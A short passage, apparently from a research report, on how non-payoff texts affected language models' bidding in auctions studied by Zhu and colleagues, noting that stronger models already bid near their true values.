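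None of these texts changed the induced game, so a designer who predicted behaviour from payoffs alone would have expected no effect. The effect may be smaller with stronger models. Those that Zhu and colleagues tested already bid close to their true values, so they had little room to improve. About 45% of the stronger models' plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% for the four main models.
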